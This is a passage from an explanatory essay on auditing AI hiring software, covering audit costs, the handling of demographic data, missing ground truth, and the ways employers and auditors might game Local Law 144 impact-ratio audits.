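
### Cost, privacy and missing answers

A basic audit costs less than employers might expect. Reading 300 discarded applications takes about 30 hours. The 1% bound holds whether the software discarded 50,000 applications or 500,000, although 1% of the larger pile is ten times as many people. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), by the auditing firm Eticas, claims that the firm's software can produce Local Law 144 audits at a fraction of the cost of manual ones. Eticas sells that software, and the law's ratios are among the easiest things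 to calculate. Swap tests are harder for a small employer, which may never have 400 vacancies, but its vendor could run them across many clients.

Comparing groups requires information about race, sex or disability that applicants may not want to give and that could influence a reviewer. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* addresses this by using the information only for the audit and keeping it out of the scoring software. But Dwork and Ilvento note that an employer may not be allowed to ask whether applicants are parents, so it could treat men and women equally overall without discovering that it was rejecting mothers.

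The hardest objection is that nobody knows which of the discarded applicants would have done the job well. If the person reading an elusion sample favors the same kinds of applicants as the ranker, she will repeat its mistakes. Having two people read the sample separately can at least show how much the answer depends on the reader. An employer doesn't need to know who was best to measure selection rates, the effect of a swap or what a manager opened, but it can't conclude from these measurements that its software is choosing well.

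### When the audit becomes the target

Employers will also adapt to the audit, as applicants adapt to the ranker. In the opening example, an employer could bring the ranking stage's impact ratio up to 1.0 by adding 30 more people from group B to the bottom of the list, so that it showed 40 people from each group. If the manager still read only the first fifty, she would hire the same five people. Her viewing log would show that she hadn't opened the added files, so the employer might then ask her to open every file for a few seconds.

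Auditors can cheat as well, by trying several time periods or thresholds and reporting the one that looks best. This is harder if an outsider chooses the vacancies and measures after the hiring is over, but only if the employer had to keep complete records from the start. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks on governance and risk assessment to the law's ratios. An auditor could use those checks to find out who receives a bad result and whether that person can change the cut-off.

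Employers would probably publish more honest audits if the results could not be used against them in court. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had offered such protection when the paper was written. But applicants like those suing Workday already struggle to get a vendor's test results, and this protection would take away some of the evidence they need.
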